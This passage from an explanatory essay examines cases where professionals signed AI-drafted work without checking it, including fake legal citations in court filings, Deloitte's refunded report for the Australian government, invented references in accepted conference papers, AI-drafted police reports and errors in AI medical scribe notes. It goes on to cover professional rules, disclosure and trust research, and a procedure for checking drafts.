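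The barrister also argued that the legal principles were sound and that other decisions supported them. The court replied that this "entirely misses the point". A judge who reads a citation assumes that the barrister has found a decision in which a court applied the principle. If the barrister hasn't found one, she has misled the judge about her own work, even if the principle is correct.

AI's role is clearer in the other case, in which a man was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million. Of 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to decisions that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. Many of the others did not contain the words quoted from them. The client had produced the citations with AI tools and online searches, and his solicitor used them without checking.

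The solicitor should have opened the decisions before signing his witness statement. In the housing case, the barrister failed to check her citations before filing. The law centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations, and it failed to look these up even after the council's warning.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and had already reached 361 in 2026. People representing themselves account for more of the American cases than lawyers do.

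An entry may record only a warning, so the 2,184 entries are not all punishments. Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover every fake citation, so nobody can use it to calculate how often lawyers file them. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for them.

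### A consultancy report and a summer reading list

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the government's system for penalising benefit claimants who miss their obligations. Paoli (2025) reports that Deloitte agreed to refund part of its $290,000 fee because of alleged AI-generated errors, including references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

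A welfare academic had noticed the false references and contacted a journalist. DEWR, the government department that commissioned the report, released emails that include the journalist's question about the quotation. Deloitte had attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a ruling by "Justice Davis". The judge's name was Davies, and the journalist said no such passage appeared in her orders. According to the invented passage, the government could not lawfully reduce someone's benefits based on an assumption without evidence.

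In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", so the firm had a procedure for checking reports that its staff did not follow. The department also missed the errors and published the report.

A corrected version disclosed that the team had used an AI tool, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been right from the start, but a client who pays for recommendations based on research has not received what it paid for if some of the research doesn't exist.

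Newspapers can make the same mistake with material they buy. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list in which only five of the 15 books were real. The others were invented titles attributed to well-known authors, such as a climate novel supposedly by Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list and had not checked it. He worked for a company that supplied supplements to newspapers, and neither the company nor the newspaper caught the mistake. The writer, the company or the newspaper could have found it by looking up the books in a library catalogue, which takes a few seconds per title, but the company and the newspaper could each assume that someone earlier had done so.

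### Invented references in accepted papers

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication, does not reliably catch invented references. In January 2026 GPTZero, an AI-detection company, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 papers, about 1% of those accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero sells a tool for finding such references, so it benefits from publicity about them.

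*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a higher estimate, that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. The difference suggests that the count depends a lot on the method, since a reference to a real paper can look invented if its title is garbled.

The authors had the first and best chance to catch these references, because they were supposed to have read the papers they cited. The reviewers had the next chance, but reviewers concentrate on the argument and the experiments and seldom open every reference. Some may not have read the paper closely at all. Naito also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for another large conference, ICLR 2026.

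The NeurIPS organisers said that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, which is true of an experiment whose results don't depend on the reference. But readers also use references to judge whether the authors know the earlier work, and an invented one is evidence that they did not read what they cited.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some American police officers use software, such as Axon's Draft One, that turns audio from their body cameras into a draft report for them to edit and sign. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police they would not accept reports drafted this way. They gave the example of an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

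If the officer who submitted that report checked it, he missed the error even though he knew who had been there. A prosecutor would have had no reason to doubt the name. An error like this can also damage a case later, because a defence lawyer can ask the officer why he signed a false statement.

The audio that the software drafts from also lacks some of what a report needs. Whether a search was lawful may depend on what the officer saw and why it made him suspicious. If the draft supplies a plausible reason and the officer accepts it, the court gets the software's guess as if it were his judgement at the time. He may not notice the substitution when he rereads the report months later, before testifying.

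In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Draft One did not keep its original drafts, so nobody could later tell which sentences in a report the officer had written and which he had kept from the AI's draft.

Since January 2026, California has required police to state in a report if it was written wholly or partly with AI. The officer must also sign to verify that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police must keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings it used. The signature alone shows little about how carefully the officer read the draft, but a defence lawyer can compare the first draft with the final report and ask him about a sentence he left unchanged.

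### Medical notes and what they leave out

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor checks and approves. For *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), Blease, Kharko and colleagues surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Among those users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their notes. While 41% corrected nearly all the notes, 16% corrected a tenth or fewer. Most thought the errors were minor or moderate, but 14% rated them significant to critical.

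Like a low override rate, a small number of corrected notes doesn't prove that doctors read carelessly. Doctors can report only the errors they noticed, and in the simulation with drafted messages to patients, doctors missed about two thirds of the planted errors.

Omissions are especially easy to miss. In *For the record*, a review of 57 studies, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems invented 1.47% of the sentences in their notes and left out 3.45% of the clinically important sentences in the transcripts. Forty-four percent of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

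The omissions are more common than those percentages suggest, because a transcript is much longer than a note. Suppose a consultation has 200 sentences and the note has 20. At these rates, the note would on average contain 0.3 invented sentences and omit 6.9 sentences from the consultation. Counting only the errors that could change the patient's care, omissions would outnumber inventions by about nine to one. The ratio depends on the assumed lengths.

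A doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice that a fluent note has left something out, such as chest pain the patient mentioned while putting on his coat. One doctor in the British survey complained that the software could "miss important bits".

Doctors leave things out of their own notes too. O'Kane and colleagues found that AI omitted less than clinicians did in direct comparisons, although it added more irrelevant or invented detail. A practice could therefore get fuller records from an AI scribe. But a doctor who approves a draft may not know what it leaves out, because she didn't choose the omissions as she would when writing her own note.

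In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. About two thirds of the AI users in the British survey saw at least 26 patients a day, which at that rate would mean nearly two hours of editing. Yet 80% said that the software reduced the time they spent on documentation. Their notes may be shorter or better than the ones in the simulations, but some doctors are probably also editing less thoroughly.

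### What the professions now require

Lawyers have the clearest duty to check. The High Court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of judgments, before relying on them. English lawyers had had such guidance since 2023, but the court concluded that guidance alone was not enough. It called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, and said it would ask about them in future cases.

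In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. Senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI use for their firms. A lawyer must tell a client about AI use if the client asks, or if the AI output will influence an important decision in the case. A lawyer who charges by the hour may bill for the time she spends instructing the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the time the tool saved her.

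The opinion is advisory, but some courts have made checking a formal requirement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a state court rule requiring people who file documents to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule about AI but decided against it, though lawyers there must still check their citations under the ordinary rules.

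Scientific authors usually have to disclose their use of AI as well as check its output. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not allow AI to be listed as an author, because it cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy. Authors must describe how they used AI and take responsibility for everything in the paper, including the references. ICLR adopted similar rules for its 2026 conference and applied them to reviewers too.

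Journalists have no single code. The Associated Press told its staff in 2023 to treat AI output as unvetted source material and check it as they would a tip from a stranger. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

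The exemption lets a publisher either tell readers that it used AI or have someone review the text. This makes sense if the review is thorough. If an editor rubber-stamps the article, readers get neither a careful check nor a warning that they may need to check it themselves.

### Can someone else do the checking?

A professional can delegate checking to a junior but remains answerable for the result. The High Court said a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work. The rules for English solicitors likewise make them accountable for work others do on their behalf.

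Delegation can still be a good way to check a draft. A trainee can look up 40 court decisions as well as a partner can, and more cheaply. The partner should tell him exactly what to check, make sure he has enough time, and look up a few of the decisions herself. If she only asks him whether the references "look all right", she won't know what he checked. But she can't delegate the judgement she vouches for by signing, so if the client is paying for her opinion on whether to sue, she has to form that opinion herself.

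Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes an extreme example from New York. A lawyer let other people use his login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. One brief still contained a line of AI output introducing a "revised and more coherent version of the text". The court found that the lawyer had abandoned duties he was not allowed to delegate.

Another lawyer in New York left the checking to AI. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 decisions he had cited did not exist. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of checking with AI programs and never checked the citations himself. He suggested that the programs had introduced the errors. The judge did not believe much of this, but even if it was true, he had broken the rules by citing decisions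 he had not read.

He had repeated the mistake in two later filings, so Failla entered judgment against his client without deciding the dispute on its merits. In October, she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the false citations, according to the National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The client probably had no way of knowing that nobody had checked the brief.

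Specialist legal tools reduce the risk but don't remove it. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which AI research tools that retrieve real legal documents still gave false information in 17–33% of cases. Newer versions may do better, but a lawyer would need evidence of that before checking their output less.

Naito argues that an AI system can't settle whether another AI system is right, because someone would have to verify the verifier. Taken literally, this would also rule out human checkers, who make mistakes too. It is more useful to distinguish AI warnings from AI all-clears. If a program warns that a reference number belongs to a different case, the lawyer can check this in a minute, but if it finds no problems, she still doesn't know whether there are any. AI can therefore help her find errors sooner, but she shouldn't use it to decide which citations not to check herself.

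### What readers need disclosure for

A reader may need to know about AI use for practical reasons. Knowing can help her decide how much to check for herself, since fluent writing is weaker evidence of care in an AI draft than in a human one. It can help her ask the right questions, as when a defence lawyer asks an officer which words in a report were his. It can also help her see whether she is getting the expert judgement she paid for.

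A notice that "AI may have been used in preparing this document" doesn't tell the reader which parts AI wrote or whether anyone checked them. If a firm puts the notice on every document, it doesn't distinguish one from another either. The engineer could tell the buyer much more in three sentences: "An AI system drafted sections 2 and 4 from my inspection notes. I checked every measurement against those notes. The diagnosis is my own." Those sentences are useful only if they are true, so she should write them after the review.

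Naito points out that readers cannot verify most disclosures, so they must treat every document as possibly AI-written anyway. This is a good objection to relying on disclosure to keep false material out of a journal or court. It is weaker when the person disclosing is a professional who could lose her licence over a false statement, because she has a strong reason to tell the truth.

Disclosing the use of AI also doesn't make up for failing to check its output. If the *Sun-Times* had printed "compiled with AI" above its reading list, readers would have been warned, but the list would still have included ten books that don't exist.

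### Does disclosure cost trust?

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently placed less trust in people and organisations that disclosed AI use than in those that did not. The experiments covered professors, analysts, managers and investment funds, among others. In one, students trusted a professor who disclosed using AI for grading about 16% less. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and rewording the disclosure did not prevent the drop. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought it accurate, and larger when someone else exposed the AI use.

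This gives professionals a selfish reason to keep quiet. Suppose a consultant loses 10 points of trust if she discloses that she used AI and 25 if she is found out. She can then expect to lose less by keeping quiet as long as her chance of being found out is below 40%. Compulsory disclosure wouldn't eliminate the loss of trust, but honest consultants would no longer be at a disadvantage because only they admit to using AI.

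Other experiments suggest that the size of the loss depends on what readers think the disclosure means. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Readers seemed to assume that AI had written everything without supervision. A label that says what the AI did could therefore correct a false impression. *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (Toff and Simon, 2023) found that Americans had less trust in news organisations that labelled articles as AI-generated, but that listing the articles' sources largely offset this effect.

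Fuller disclosure does not always reassure people, though. O'Kane and colleagues describe a study of AI scribes in which 81.6% of patients agreed to the recording after a brief explanation, but only 55.3% did after a longer one that covered data storage and the companies involved. The patients who refused may have had good reasons, and a doctor who keeps the explanation short so that more patients agree gives them little choice.

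These experiments show how disclosure affects trust, but not whether people trusted the work too much before the disclosure. If no one has checked a report, readers are right to lose some trust in it. Most of the experiments also used short descriptions of strangers, and a client who has worked with the same accountant for ten years might react differently.

### How to check a draft before signing it

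Different kinds of claims need different checks. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a commercial analysis of 3,609 AI errors in American court cases, which classified 53% as invented citations, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. The analysis covers only errors that courts noticed, but it suggests that a reviewer who checks only whether each source exists would miss nearly half of the errors.

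The table applies a fuller procedure to a ten-page report with 40 citations. All the times are assumptions.

| What to check | How to check it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 citations | Open every source. Confirm the author, title and date, and find the passage that supports the sentence. | 40 × 3 = 120 minutes |
| 12 quotations | Match every word with the original, and read the paragraph around it. | 12 × 1 = 12 minutes |
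| 14 figures | Recompute each one from the original numbers, and check the units and dates. | 14 × 2 = 28 minutes |
| 8 inferences | Argue from the evidence to the conclusion without looking at the draft, and try at least one other explanation. | 8 × 5 = 40 minutes |
| Omissions | Go through the notes and source material, list what the reader needs to know, and look for each item in the draft. | 40 minutes |

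Checking the whole report takes the engineer four hours, including two for the citations. If she spends half an hour producing the draft and would have needed ten hours to write the report herself, she saves five and a half hours. If she could have written it herself in four hours, using the AI draft takes her half an hour longer.

Before studying the draft closely, the professional should list what the reader needs, so that the draft doesn't shape her list. She should also check quotations, including those from witnesses and records. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in that appeal.

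Checking a sample of the citations is a poor substitute for opening them all. Suppose three of the 40 are invented and a manager allows only 30 minutes, enough for ten. If the reviewer chooses ten at random, the chance that all of them are real is

(30/40) × (29/39) × (28/38) ≈ 41%.

A better way to save time is to let the AI system cite only documents the professional has already read, and to ask it for the page number of each passage. She could also cut references the argument doesn't need. With 15 citations instead of 40, opening them would take 45 minutes.

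The professional should keep the draft, the sources and a record of what she checked. The barrister in the housing case had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she could not show the court where the false citations had come from.

If she finds an invented source, she should find a real source for the sentence it supported or remove that sentence, then check whether the report's conclusion still holds. Vaquill describes an Oregon case in which lawyers deleted fake decisions from a brief but left the statements of law in place, and the court called this a cover-up. If she has already sent the report, she should tell the reader at once what was wrong and how it happened.
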